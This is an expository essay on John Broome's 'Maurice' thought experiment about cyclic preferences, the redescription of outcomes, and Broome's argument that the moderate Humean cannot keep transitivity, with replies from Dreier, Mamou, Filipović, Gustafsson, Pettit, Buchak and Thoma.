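# Broome's Maurice: Cyclic Preferences and How Outcomes Are Told Apart

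## Maurice's three choices and the redescription that removes the cycle

Maurice is the subject of a thought experiment about rational choice that the philosopher and economist John Broome published in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991) and returned to in an essay, *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Maurice prefers one thing to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Standard theories of rational choice count any such cycle as a mistake. Yet Maurice can give a sensible reason for each preference, and it is hard to say where he goes wrong.

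Maurice might stay at home, visit Rome or go mountaineering, and he only ever has to choose between two of these at a time. Between home and Rome he stays at home, because sightseeing bores him. Between Rome and mountaineering he goes to Rome, because mountains frighten him. Between home and mountaineering he goes mountaineering, even though his first two choices suggest he would stay at home, because he thinks staying would be cowardly and he does not want to be a coward. He does not think it cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering. In Filipović's (2024) retelling of the story, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, he thinks of Rome as the cultured choice.

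To *prefer* A to B is to rank A strictly above B, written A ≻ B. An *outcome* is what an option brings about, under the description the agent uses to rank it. *Transitivity* requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. Let H stand for staying at home, R for Rome and M for mountaineering. Maurice has H ≻ R and R ≻ M, so transitivity requires H ≻ M, but he has M ≻ H. His preferences therefore form a cycle, H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H, with no highest or lowest option.

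The wording of the requirement makes very little difference. Decision theorists often state it for weak preference, which means ranking A at least as high as B, and Filipović shows that a cycle of strict preferences violates that version too. Broome's 1993 essay uses a more lenient wording: if you prefer A to B and B to C, it is irrational to prefer C to A. A person with no preference between A and C would meet this requirement, but Maurice does not.

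Decision theory needs transitivity because it represents preferences with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to the outcomes an agent prefers. Maurice's cyclic preferences allow no such function. The number for H would have to exceed the number for R, which would have to exceed the number for M, which would have to exceed the number for H, so the number for H would have to exceed itself. Buchak recounts in *Decision Theory* how John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms, then some utility function represents that agent as maximising expected utility. Transitivity is one of these axioms, and no utility function can represent preferences that violate it.

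There is a plainer difficulty too. Suppose someone let Maurice choose from all three options at once. A natural rule, which Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls the Maximization Rule, permits an option only if the agent prefers no other available option to it. For each of Maurice's options there is another that he prefers, so the rule permits him nothing. (Cyclic preferences may also expose him to a money pump, a series of trades in which he pays for something he could have kept for free.)

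### Splitting home in two

The cycle can be removed by distinguishing the two occurrences of H, which stand for slightly different outcomes. In one, Maurice is at home having passed up Rome. In the other, he is at home having passed up the mountains, which would make him a coward in his own eyes. The house is the same, but he cares about the difference, and decision theorists commonly hold that the description of an outcome should include everything the agent cares about. Gustafsson defines a final outcome that way, and Buchak finds the same idea in the theory Leonard Savage published in 1954.

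So let Hr be staying at home when Rome was the alternative, and Hm staying at home when mountaineering was the alternative. This move is *redescription*: splitting one outcome into several by adding detail. Broome calls it "reindividuation", and other writers speak of "fine individuation". Now go back over the three choices. When Maurice picks home over Rome, what he gets is Hr, so his first preference is Hr ≻ R. The second stays as it was, R ≻ M. When he picks the climb over home, what he turns down is Hm, so the third is M ≻ Hm. Joined end to end they read

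Hr ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hm

and the ring has become a line. Give Hr the number 3, R the number 2, M the number 1 and Hm the number 0, and in every one of his choices Maurice takes the higher number. Only the order of the numbers matters here; 100, 7, 2 and −5 would do just as well. He has made the same choices as before and given the same reasons for them.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, writes the ranking in this form. Filipović instead labels the two outcomes in which Maurice stays home as staying home without being a coward and staying home while being one. Both labellings pick out the same pair in Maurice's case, but Mamou's shows which option he refused, while Filipović's shows why the refusal matters to him.

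The cycle disappears only if Hr and Hm count as two outcomes and Maurice prefers Hr to Hm. If he were indifferent between them, his preferences would still form a cycle: Hr above R, R above M, M above Hm, and Hm level with Hr. The second condition is easy to overlook because none of his three choices tests it. The four outcomes make six pairs, and he can face only three of them, which don't include Hr and Hm.

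| Pair | Numbers | Can Maurice face it as a choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Hr and R | 3 and 2 | Yes: home or Rome |
| R and M | 2 and 1 | Yes: Rome or mountaineering |
| M and Hm | 1 and 0 | Yes: mountaineering or home |
| Hr and M | 3 and 1 | No: with mountaineering as the alternative, staying at home is Hm |
| R and Hm | 2 and 0 | No: with Rome as the alternative, staying at home is Hr |
| Hr and Hm | 3 and 0 | No: each requires an alternative other than home |

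A person's preference between two outcomes is *practical* if he could face a choice between them, and *non-practical* if he could not. Filipović associates non-practical preferences with the philosopher James Dreier, who based a reply to Broome on them in 1996, but the phrase "practical preferences" is Broome's own, and Mamou quotes it from the 1993 essay.

A non-practical preference is odd because no choice Maurice makes could ever reveal it. No travel agent could offer him both Hr and M, for example, since staying at home is no longer Hr once mountaineering is on offer. He can still have a view about them. If asked to compare a day at home with nothing on his conscience and a day of terror on a rock face, he may well say that he would rather have the day at home. After the split, his three practical preferences form an open chain, which cannot break transitivity by itself. Given these preferences,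 transitivity requires him to have Hr ≻ M, R ≻ Hm and Hr ≻ Hm as well, and he will never get the chance to act against any of those.

The story covers only choices between two options, but the new ranking suggests what Maurice would do if all three were open. Staying home would then mean turning down both Rome and the climb. If turning down the climb is enough to make staying home cowardly, home ranks last and he goes to Rome. The Maximization Rule, which permitted none of the options when his preferences were cyclic, now permits one of them.

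Splitting any one of the three outcomes would remove the cycle. Home is the right one to split for Maurice because the cowardice lies in staying at home. Mamou imagines a woman, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city, and home over Rome because she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed at home. For her, Rome is the outcome to split. An observer who saw only the choices could not tell her from Maurice, and so would not know which outcome to split.

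### Reasons that apply in one pairing only

Such cases are easy to build. Filipović's method is to use options with at least two features that the agent cares about, where those features clash in some pairings and not in others. The resulting reasons are "matchup-based". In one well-known example, a diner chooses between two pieces of fruit, and a companion gets the other. He takes a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when the choice is between the two apples he politely takes the small one. Politeness produces the cycle here, as cowardice does for Maurice, and redescribing the outcomes removes it in both cases. Taking the large apple and leaving an orange is one outcome, and taking the large apple and leaving the small one is a different, ruder outcome.

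Mamou attributes this fruit cycle to the economist Amartya Sen, but it seems to be Philip Pettit's, according to *Homework 2* (2019), a problem sheet for a university course in decision theory. Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote Sen's own fruit case at length in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. A woman at a dinner table can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing, and out of good manners she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Her choices reverse when the menu grows, instead of forming a cycle of three. This violates the standard consistency conditions that economists place on choice, among them the weak axiom of revealed preference (roughly, someone who picks x when y is available should not elsewhere pick y when x is available). As with the cycle, the inconsistency disappears if taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving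 another count as different outcomes. She then ranks taking an apple and leaving one above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether any set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. That seems right about Maurice. His choices look like a muddle when they are written as H, R and M with no reasons attached.

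Reasons can also be brought in without splitting outcomes. Bossert and Suzumura leave the outcomes as they are and add a list of pairs, each pairing a menu with an option that some norm forbids a person to take from it. They then require only that the person's choice be at least as good as every option the norm permits. For Sen's diner, the list has one entry, which forbids taking the apple from a basket that holds only one. For Maurice, the norm would forbid choosing home when the alternative is mountaineering, and his choices would then fit the simple ranking H ≻ R ≻ M. This removes the cycle without distinguishing Hr from Hm. But it turns cowardice into a prohibition, whereas the four-outcome ranking lets Maurice weigh cowardice against his fear. He now finds being a coward worse than the climb. On a more frightening mountain he might not, and the ranking could reflect that change by putting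 Hm above M.

Some cycles have a different source. Gustafsson describes a person choosing among cups of coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. This person cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers the cup with less sugar, to limit their intake. They can taste the difference between one lump and three, and there they prefer three because they like sweet coffee. So they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. This cycle has the same form as Maurice's, and here too one consideration, taste, affects only one of the pairings. But the cup with one lump contains the same sugar and tastes the same whichever cup the drinker turned down, whereas staying at home really is a different outcome for Maurice once he has refused the mountains. The coffee cycle arises because the drinker can taste a large difference in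 sugar but not small ones. Gustafsson mentions further sources, such as scoring options on three criteria and preferring whichever does better on at least two of them, where the rule for combining the scores produces the cycle.

Relabelling an outcome "one lump when three was the alternative" would also remove the coffee cycle, but the label would mark nothing that the drinker cares about. Broome saw the danger that if anyone may split any outcome in this way, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity. The problem mattered to him well beyond Maurice's case. Broome (2023), in *John Broome*, the annotated list of publications on his website, describes *Weighing Goods* as a study that applies techniques from economics to fundamental questions in ethics, particularly the foundations of utilitarianism. Its topics include the value of equality and the foundations of decision theory. The book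 replaces "Maurice prefers A to B" with "A is better than B" and asks whether the axioms of preference also hold for goodness.

On Filipović's account, Broome gives those axioms the same standing as the laws of logic, so a man with good reasons for cyclic preferences is a problem for him. If cowardice makes staying at home worse, then staying at home with cowardice and staying at home without it are different outcomes. The second is better than the first, and the betterness ordering is preserved. But Broome then has to explain which differences between outcomes are of this kind and which, like the coffee drinker's, are only differences in labels.

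## Broome's argument that transitivity is empty unless some preferences are irrational

Splitting home in two removed one cycle. Splitting every option in the same way would make any choices transitive.

To prove this, we replace each option x with "x when the alternative is y", once for every y. Home becomes Hr and Hm, as before. Rome becomes Rh and Rm, depending on whether the alternative is home or mountaineering, and mountaineering becomes Mh and Mr. Maurice can face only three pairs of these six outcomes as choices: Hr and Rh, Rm and Mr, and Mh and Hm. Each outcome belongs to exactly one pair.

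Transitivity links two preferences only when they share an outcome. Here no two practical preferences do, so transitivity never links them.

Maurice's practical preferences still need not conflict indirectly, through a chain that includes non-practical ones. This can be shown with a utility function that assigns 1 to each outcome he chooses and 0 to each outcome he rejects.

| Choice | Chosen, scored 1 | Rejected, scored 0 |
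|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Hr | Rh |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rm | Mr |
| Home or mountaineering | Mh | Hm |

No outcome appears in two rows, so none ever needs both numbers. Ranking all six by their scores gives a complete, transitive ranking that agrees with every choice he makes. It would do so whatever he chose: if he had picked Rome over home, Rh would get the 1 and Hr the 0. (If he is indifferent within a pair, both outcomes get a 1.)

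The three pairwise choices among H, R and M can go eight ways. With the outcomes left whole, transitivity permits six of these, one for each ranking of the three, and rules out the two cycles. After the full split it permits all eight. With five options there are 1,024 possible patterns of strict pairwise choice and only 120 rankings, so the split permits another 904. Transitivity doesn't constrain choices from larger menus either, since "x when the menu was S" also belongs to only one menu.

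To remove a cycle among three options, Filipović splits only one of them, as Maurice did. His example of an investor called Herb shows why this is alarming. Herb is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, and his only objective is a higher return. But he hates the idea of Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative, hates the idea of Volkswagen when Renault is the alternative, and likes Fiat well enough next to Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If we split Fiat into two options, Herb is as consistent as Maurice. Mamou quotes Broome's question from *Weighing Goods*, "Where will it all end?" The *emptiness problem* is that no pattern of choices can violate transitivity if options can be redescribed without limit.

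### Two remedies with one effect

Maurice avoids cyclic preferences only because he may count Hr and Hm as different outcomes and may prefer one to the other. Broome proposes two remedies, each of which removes one of these permissions in certain cases.

Broome's *principle of individuation by justifiers* limits how finely outcomes can be split. It counts two outcomes as distinct if and only if they differ in a way that would make it rational to prefer one to the other. Such a difference is called a *justifier*. The alternative is to let people split outcomes as they like but impose *rational requirements of indifference*, under which a person must rank two outcomes equally if and only if no justifier separates them.

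Suppose that turning down the mountains gives Maurice no justifier. The individuation principle then treats Hr and Hm as a single outcome, H, so he has the cyclic preferences H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H. The indifference requirement treats them as two outcomes but requires him to be indifferent between them, which also produces a cycle. Now suppose that cowardice is a justifier. The individuation principle then treats Hr and Hm as distinct, and the indifference requirement lets him prefer Hr to Hm. On either approach, his preferences are transitive and he is rational. Filipović quotes Broome's remark that a justifier "is simply the opposite of a rational requirement of indifference".

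The match is exact only if transitivity has its usual strength. *Can a Humean be moderate?* states a weaker condition that forbids only cycles of strict preferences. Under the indifference requirement, Maurice could satisfy this condition by also being indifferent between Hr and M and between R and Hm. Standard transitivity rules this out because it commits him to Hr ≻ Hm.

Mamou takes the individuation principle to imply that Maurice's Hr and Hm are identical. This is too strong, because the principle implies this only if nothing about refusing the climb justifies a preference between them, and Broome thinks something may.

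*Decision Theory and Rationality* (Buchak 2009), a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book of the same name, contains a more neutral rule that takes no view about which preferences are rational. This invariance principle allows two options to count as different only if they are not materially equivalent. It suits cases where only the wording changes. When a disease threatens 600 people, "200 people are saved" and "400 lives are lost" describe the same result, though people often choose differently depending on which they read. But the principle doesn't help with the emptiness problem, because any two outcomes produced by the full split are materially different. For example, a day at home after refusing Rome has a different history from a day at home after refusing the mountains.

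### Why the moderate Humean cannot use either remedy

Broome argues against a view of practical reason that goes back to David Hume, who saw nothing unreasonable in preferring the end of the world to a scratched finger. *What's Special about Humeanism* calls the view perhaps the default position, and says that some form of it underlies the theories of rationality that decision theorists and game theorists use. A Humean in Broome's sense believes that no preference can be irrational on its own. The *moderate Humean* adds that some preferences are irrational in combination, which the *extreme Humean* denies.

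According to *Can a Humean be moderate?*, moderate Humeans recognise two kinds of constraint. One connects means with ends: if you prefer the result of action A to the result of action B, and have no intrinsic preference between the actions themselves, it is irrational to prefer B to A. The other is consistency, which includes transitivity and the remaining axioms of decision theory. Broome's argument concerns consistency. Its steps, drawn from sections 5.4 and 5.5 of *Weighing Goods* and from the 1993 essay, are these:

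1. The moderate Humean holds that rationality requires transitive preferences.
2. If people may split outcomes without limit and may have any preference between the results, every pattern of practical preferences is compatible with transitivity.
3. So transitivity constrains practical preferences only if rationality forbids some splits or requires some indifferences.
4. Either remedy implies that some single preference, such as a preference for Hr over Hm where no justifier separates them, is irrational whatever else the person prefers.
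5. No Humean can accept that.
6. So the moderate Humean must allow any pattern of practical preferences whatsoever.

Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". Since few people want to be extreme Humeans, Mamou reads the argument as a *reductio* that leaves anti-Humeanism as the only plausible position.

The proof by scores secures step 2. Step 4 is easier to resist, at least for the individuation principle. A Humean might say that merging Hr and Hm criticises nobody's preferences and is a matter of bookkeeping, like deciding that two entries in a ledger refer to the same sale. But the principle merges two outcomes exactly where a preference between them would be irrational. Whoever keeps the books by that rule has to know first which preferences those are. (Mamou rejects the step for a different reason: he thinks decision theory has no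 say over how outcomes are described.)

There is also a gap between step 6 and the conclusion because, as Broome concedes, transitivity still constrains non-practical preferences. If Maurice prefers Hr to Rh and Rh to Mr, he must prefer Hr to Mr, even though he can never choose between those two. A moderate Humean can insist on this and an extreme Humean will not, so the two positions remain distinct, though they differ only over a constraint that no pattern of choices could violate.

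How much that is worth depends on what a preference is. In an introductory chapter of *Ethics out of Economics* on a different subject, Broome (1999) adopts a definition common in economics books, that a person prefers A to B if she would choose A given a choice between them. He grants that it needs repair, because someone who is indifferent also chooses one or the other. Taken strictly, the definition gives no clear sense to a preference between Hr and M, because a choice between them can't arise. A Humean who wants to base her moderation on non-practical preferences therefore needs an account of preference that goes beyond choice, and James Dreier tried to provide one in 1996.

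She might also hope that another axiom will constrain preferences where transitivity cannot, but the same problem affects independence, the axiom that a preference between two gambles should not depend on a part they share. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the standard counterexample, and *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* gives it with these amounts. One choice is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The other is between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first case and the 10% chance in the second. Yet the two choices differ only in a shared 89% chance, which pays $500,000 in the first and nothing in the second, so independence forbids the combination. A common defence is that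 ending up with nothing is worse if you regret turning down a certain $500,000. Broome treats this defence as he treats Maurice's case. If regret justifies a preference, "nothing" and "nothing, with regret" are two outcomes and the choices are consistent. Suppose $2,500,000 has a utility of 12, $500,000 a utility of 10, plain nothing 0 and nothing with regret −20. The certain sum then beats the gamble by 10 to 9.9, and in the other choice the 10% chance wins by 1.2 to 1.1. If regret doesn't justify a preference, people who choose this way are irrational. And if anybody may split "nothing" for any reason, independence is as empty as transitivity.

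### Justifiers and goodness

The argument now depends on which differences are justifiers. In *Weighing Goods*, Broome (1991) applies the methods of utility theory to goodness instead of preferences, and he also answers this question in terms of goodness. On Filipović's reading, a fact about an outcome can be a justifier if it changes how good the outcome is. This test is external because it depends on whether staying at home after refusing the mountains really would be cowardly, and Maurice could be wrong about that.

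This is less severe than it sounds, because Broome's notion of a person's good is broad. In the 1999 chapter, Broome counts fun as good for a person even when it leads to nothing later, and says that her tastes help determine what is good for her. If kayaking thrills you more than climbing, kayaking is better for you. So many ordinary likes and dislikes can supply justifiers.

They also supply hard cases. In one, Filipović, following Bermúdez, keeps Maurice's preferences but changes his reason. This Maurice knows that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to the mountains. He would not watch anything about Rome, so he would not feel silly staying at home after turning down Rome. Home now splits into "home and feeling silly" and "home and not feeling silly", and the cycle disappears as before. This raises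 the question of whether the silliness is a justifier.

Filipović suspects that Broome would say no. Elsewhere in *Weighing Goods*, Broome rejects a split between outcomes because comparing an outcome with different alternatives may bring different considerations to mind without changing how good the outcome is. But Filipović is far from sure, and there is a fair case for answering yes. An evening spent feeling foolish is a slightly worse evening, and on the broad notion of good that seems to be enough for a yes.

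If the answer is yes, Filipović asks what separates Maurice's silliness from Herb's hatred of Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. Both are bad feelings triggered by a particular alternative, and he thinks Broome would need a list of permitted feelings to tell them apart. Perhaps a simpler distinction would do. Maurice would feel embarrassed on the sofa, so his embarrassment is part of what he gets by staying at home. Herb hates the idea of a purchase, and we aren't told that owning the shares would make him unhappy. But if Herb felt a pang each time he checked his portfolio, this distinction would no longer separate him from Maurice. If the answer is no, Filipović asks why Maurice should care about a rule that requires him to ignore something he minds.

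A charge of circularity underlies the hard case. Bermúdez, as Buchak reports his objection, argues that anyone who uses the individuation principle to judge an agent must already know whether it is rational to have a preference between the two outcomes, which is the kind of thing a theory of rational preference was supposed to tell us. He concludes that the principle may help to explain and predict what people do but cannot help to assess it. Filipović extends the charge to goodness. To decide whether Maurice may prefer not to feel silly, we have to know whether the silliness changes the value of staying at home. To decide that, he says, we have to know whether Maurice can rationally tell the two evenings apart.

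The second half of that circle is open to dispute because it requires the value of an outcome to depend on which preferences are rational. Broome does not say that it does, and he leaves open whether a person's preferences determine her good. Someone who could establish independently that embarrassment makes an evening worse could avoid the circle, but she would be relying on a theory of what is good for people, which the axioms of decision theory do not contain. Bermúdez is then asking for that theory more than proving that the principle is circular, and the documentary shows how detailed the theory would have to be.

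### Gustafsson's change to the wording

Gustafsson accepts that decision theory needs a rule for telling outcomes apart, but he thinks Broome's version can treat plainly different outcomes as the same. His objection relies on *preferential gaps*: a person has a gap between two outcomes when she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. For example, somebody might find a year in a silent monastery and a year on tour with a jazz band so unlike that no ranking seems right, not even a tie. If rationality requires a gap between these two years, it is irrational to prefer either to the other. No justifier then separates them, so by Broome's principle they are the same outcome.

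Gustafsson replaces it with the *Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference*: treat two final outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between having the one for sure and having the other for sure. Requiring a gap is different from requiring indifference, so the two years stay distinct. The two principles disagree only where a gap is permissible and a preference is not, so they are equivalent if rational people never have gaps. Gustafsson later argues that gaps are irrational, but he needs a rule of individuation before then.

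The new wording is no easier for a Humean to accept. It still relies on judgments that rationality requires indifference between particular outcomes, and Bermúdez can ask where those judgments come from, as he asked Broome.

It also faces a puzzle about identity. The coffee drinker can taste the difference only between one lump of sugar and three. If she must be indifferent between cups she cannot tell apart, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one is not the same as three, which is impossible because identity is transitive. Gustafsson answers that she can tell neighbouring cups apart indirectly. The cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three and the cup with two does not, which is a noticeable difference between one lump and two. All three cups therefore count as distinct outcomes. Her preferences among them are still cyclic, so distinguishing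 the outcomes does not excuse them.

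## Replies that leave the description of outcomes to the agent

A Humean who wants to keep transitivity needs an example of somebody who violates it, without calling any single preference irrational. She might start with Maurice's own attitudes. He tells Hr and Hm apart because he minds being a coward. Someone who made the same three choices but didn't mind being a coward would have no reason to tell them apart, and that person's preferences would still be cyclic.

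James Dreier based his 1996 reply to Broome on this difference. He would ask whether Maurice prefers mountaineering to home because he cares about turning down mountaineering to stay at home. If Maurice does care, he faces two different ways of staying at home, and his preferences can be consistent. If he doesn't, perhaps because he never noticed the circle or noticed it and didn't mind, his preferences are irrational. Buchak states the underlying rule that two outcomes count as different if and only if the agent actually has a preference between them.

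Broome would tell Maurice when he must be indifferent between two outcomes, whereas Dreier only asks whether he is. If Maurice is indifferent between Hr and Hm, neither that indifference nor any of his three choices is a mistake on its own, but together they make his preferences cyclic again. A moderate Humean can object to that combination without objecting to any part of it.

A Maurice who says he cares about the difference between the two ways of staying home can still have intransitive preferences. Transitivity commits him to non-practical preferences such as Hr ≻ M, which ranks a day at home that involves no cowardice above the climb. If he compares the two and still prefers the climb, he has M ≻ Hr, Hr ≻ R and R ≻ M, which form a new cycle even after home is split into two outcomes.

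On Dreier's test, two people could take identical holidays all their lives, one of them rationally and the other not. He still thinks the theory has practical significance. In the passage Filipović quotes, Dreier argues that an action is rational only if the preferences behind it are, and that whether those preferences are rational depends on what else the agent prefers.

Maurice can never choose between Hr and M, but Dreier argues that he can still work out whether he prefers Hr by abstraction. He imagines choosing between home and the mountains if staying home weren't cowardly, and sees which he would like more. People often do this. Someone who says "I'd skip the wedding if it wouldn't hurt anyone" is comparing the wedding with a harmless evening at home, which she can't have. Filipović accepts this point and finds a precedent in Savage's theory, which ranks "constant acts", acts that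 lead to the same outcome whatever the world is like. For example, you can't perform an act that would leave you soaked by rain whatever the weather, but Savage's theory requires you to rank it.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, raises two more worries for a Humean. She argues that the preferences in decision-theoretic models should stand for how people choose, or would choose if they had the option. Like the definition Broome took from economics, this gives Hr ≻ M no clear meaning. She also doubts that people generally have attitudes to outcomes described in such detail. Someone who likes coffee but wants steady nerves for a meeting may weigh the two and choose tea without ever ranking whole mornings against each other. Maurice may be similar. He is bored by Rome, afraid of mountains and ashamed of cowardice, and he may have no further attitudes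 to the outcomes. Still, if he can weigh these feelings when he chooses, he can presumably weigh them when asked about an imaginary case, and Dreier may not need more than that.

### Mauricette and Alanis

Mamou takes Dreier's criterion to be that Maurice is rational if and only if he prefers Hr to M. One of Mamou's two cases against it is Mauricette, the skier who gets homesick in Rome. She likes skiing better than being at home, whatever the alternative to home was, so she doesn't prefer Hr to M. She seems perfectly sensible, so the preference can't be necessary for rationality.

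Alanis is like Mauricette except that she prefers Hr to M. She loves skiing, but she enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome even more. She therefore passes the test, but Mamou objects that she passes for the wrong reason, because the relation between Rome and home makes sense of her circle of preferences. He concludes that the preference isn't sufficient either.

Mauricette is a good counterexample to this version of the test. Alanis is a weaker one, because a test is shown to be insufficient only by someone who passes it and is irrational, and nothing in her story makes her irrational. Maurice would be a better case if he had the preference Hr ≻ M and would also rather be a coward at home than go to Rome (Hm ≻ R). He would then pass the test, but his preferences would be cyclic: R ≻ M, M ≻ Hm and Hm ≻ R.

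These failures all come from testing one preference and splitting one outcome. Mamou considers the obvious repair, which is to test every such preference. These numbers for the six outcomes of the full split fit the three stories:

| Outcome | Maurice | Mauricette | Alanis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hr | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Hm | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rh | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rm | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Mh | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mr | 1 | 2 | 2 |

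All three people are consistent, because each takes the outcome with the higher number in all three choices (Hr or Rh, Rm or Mr, Mh or Hm). The man who would rather be a coward at home than go to Rome is inconsistent, because no numbers fit his preferences. No numbers fit the preferences of a person who doesn't care what she turned down, either. She would need the same number for Hr and Hm, the same for Rh and Rm, and the same for Mh and Mr, and her three choices make that impossible. So the repaired version of Dreier's test gives the right answer in all of these cases.

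Mamou thinks the repair is too demanding, because people would have to go through all their imaginary comparisons before they could claim to be rational. He finds it implausible that Maurice should carry this burden of proof instead of the experimenter who doubts him. There are indeed many comparisons. Six outcomes make fifteen pairs, twelve of which nobody could face as a choice, and with five options there would be 180 such pairs. But people can have consistent preferences without checking them all, and ordinary transitivity already covers far more pairs than anyone could check. To catch the careless chooser, we need only ask, for each of the three options, whether it matters to him what he gave up for it.

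It is harder to answer his other complaint, that a list of imaginary preferences doesn't explain why the person has them. The 3 and the 0 in Maurice's column show that he cares which option he refused, but we still need the story about cowardice to understand why.

### Describing outcomes by their properties

Pettit (1991), in *Decision theory and folk psychology*, starts from such explanations. On Mamou's account of the argument, people are moved by the properties of a prospect, while decision theory mentions only the prospect. Suppose John wants to go to the cinema tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who was hoping for his company. He both wants to go and doesn't, which is easy to understand if one property of the evening attracts him and another puts him off, but baffling if the evening is a single object of desire. Buchak takes the matching rule from a later work of Pettit's: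 outcomes differ if and only if they differ in properties that the agent desires or dislikes. So Maurice's two ways of staying at home differ in cowardice, and Mauricette's two visits to Rome differ in homesickness.

Pettit concludes that decision theory is incomplete, because it starts from outcomes and needs everyday psychology to determine which of them are the same. Mamou agrees that it is incomplete but finds the appeal to everyday psychology unconvincing.

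The property rule is stricter than it looks. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, describes someone choosing among three flats at the same rent. The first is 40 square metres, has a garden view and is five minutes from work. The second is 70 square metres, overlooks a lake and woods and is an hour from work. The third is 100 square metres, faces a brick wall and is half an hour from work. She prefers the second to the first for its size and view, the third to the second for its size and commute, and the first to the third for its commute and view. Like Maurice, she has a reason for every preference. But each flat's size, view and commute stay the same whichever flat she turned down, so describing the outcomes by everything she cares about still gives only three outcomes, and her preferences still form a cycle.

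The requirement therefore isn't empty under this rule, since the flat-hunter violates it even though no single preference has been forbidden to her. That doesn't settle whether she is irrational. Thoma grants that such preferences often look sensible, and concludes that instrumental rationality rules them out only for people who want stable dispositions to choose.

Buchak considers an interpreter who tries to infer a person's beliefs and desires from their preferences. An interpreter who splits outcomes as finely as possible learns almost nothing. The full split gives six outcomes, which can be strictly ranked in 720 ways. Each of Maurice's three choices eliminates half of the remaining rankings, which leaves 90. If the interpreter splits only home, there are four outcomes, and the same choices fit exactly one strict ranking. Buchak adds that with unlimited splitting we could no longer distinguish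 someone who tries to maximise expected utility but makes a mistake from someone who has a different aim.

So Buchak thinks there has to be a limit, but she doesn't choose a single rule for every purpose. Which one to use depends on how much the interpreter can know. Someone with little access to the agent's mind can fall back on a rule like Broome's as a principle of charity, and credit people with a distinction only where it would be rational to draw it. To apply Dreier's or Pettit's rule, the interpreter has to know what the agent cares about. A friend of Maurice's could ask him, but a travel agent would have only his bookings to go on. People who use the theory to guide their own choices can apply these rules as far as they know themselves. This seems good advice about evidence, but it doesn't settle which rule is right once all the facts about Maurice's mind are known. Buchak also agrees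 with Broome that rules like his go against the spirit of Humeanism.

### Leaving the description to another theory

Mamou's own reply is that decision theory doesn't determine how outcomes should be described. Suppose a textbook example involves bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, and lists the outcomes as sums of money. The author is assuming that you don't enjoy seeing a red ball. If you did, the outcomes would have to include the colour as well. Mamou's *relevance claim* is that anyone who applies decision theory to a description assumes that the description contains everything the agent cares about that bears on the choice. Otherwise there would be no point in following the theory's advice, and anyone found to be inconsistent could blame the description.

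Maurice has two descriptions of his outcomes, one with three outcomes and one with four. They can't both be complete accounts of what matters to him. If the three-outcome description is complete, he is irrational. If the four-outcome description is complete, his preferences are rational, but they belong to "a different Maurice, in a different decision problem". Choosing between the descriptions is a task for a separate theory of representation, which nobody has yet worked out. Decision theory can never show that a description leaves something out, though it can sometimes show that one contains too much. For example, if the room is equally warm whichever ball comes up, the warmth makes no difference to the bet.

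Mamou denies the premise that a moderate Humean must reject both of Broome's remedies. On his view she neither accepts nor rejects them, because her position concerns preferences under a given description, while the remedies concern which description to choose. He calls Broome's argument something like a category mistake.

Mamou writes that his paper doesn't address whether rationality demands more than consistency before anyone has settled on a description of the outcomes. He accepts that an anti-Humean argument might still succeed at that stage, even if Humeanism is safe within decision theory. He also suspects that a theory of representation would need at least one new basic attitude, something like caring, alongside belief and desire.

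This is a large concession, because the moderate Humean makes a claim about what rationality allows people to prefer, whichever theory the question belongs to. If the theory of representation turned out to include Broome's principle of individuation, her claim would be false even though it was consistent with decision theory. As Filipović accepts, the relevance claim does establish the weaker point that nobody can escape a charge of inconsistency by redescribing the outcomes afterwards.

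### Herb's shares

Filipović tests these replies on Herb, the investor who wants only a higher return but ranks Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen in a circle. Herb cares about what he turns down, so a description that contained everything he cares about would have to list Fiat twice. He can naturally add the preferences Dreier requires, such as preferring Fiat beside Renault to Volkswagen. Filipović objects that these extra preferences don't make Herb's choices look any less circular, and that anyone with cyclic preferences could use the same defence.

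He turns this into a dilemma for every way of limiting redescription. If the limits come from the agent's own concerns, the agent uses the same concerns both to decide what counts as an outcome and to rank the outcomes. If Fiat appears at two places in Herb's ranking, Herb has some reason for putting it there, and that reason is enough to make it two outcomes. These limits therefore permit far too much. If the limits come from outside, there must be some explanation of why Herb may not treat as different two things that he does see as different. The axioms of consistency can't provide it, so a further normative theory is needed, and its claims will often depend on circumstances. Staying at home may really be cowardly in a family of climbers but not elsewhere. Two people with the same preferences and the same reasoning could then differ in rationality because of where they live.

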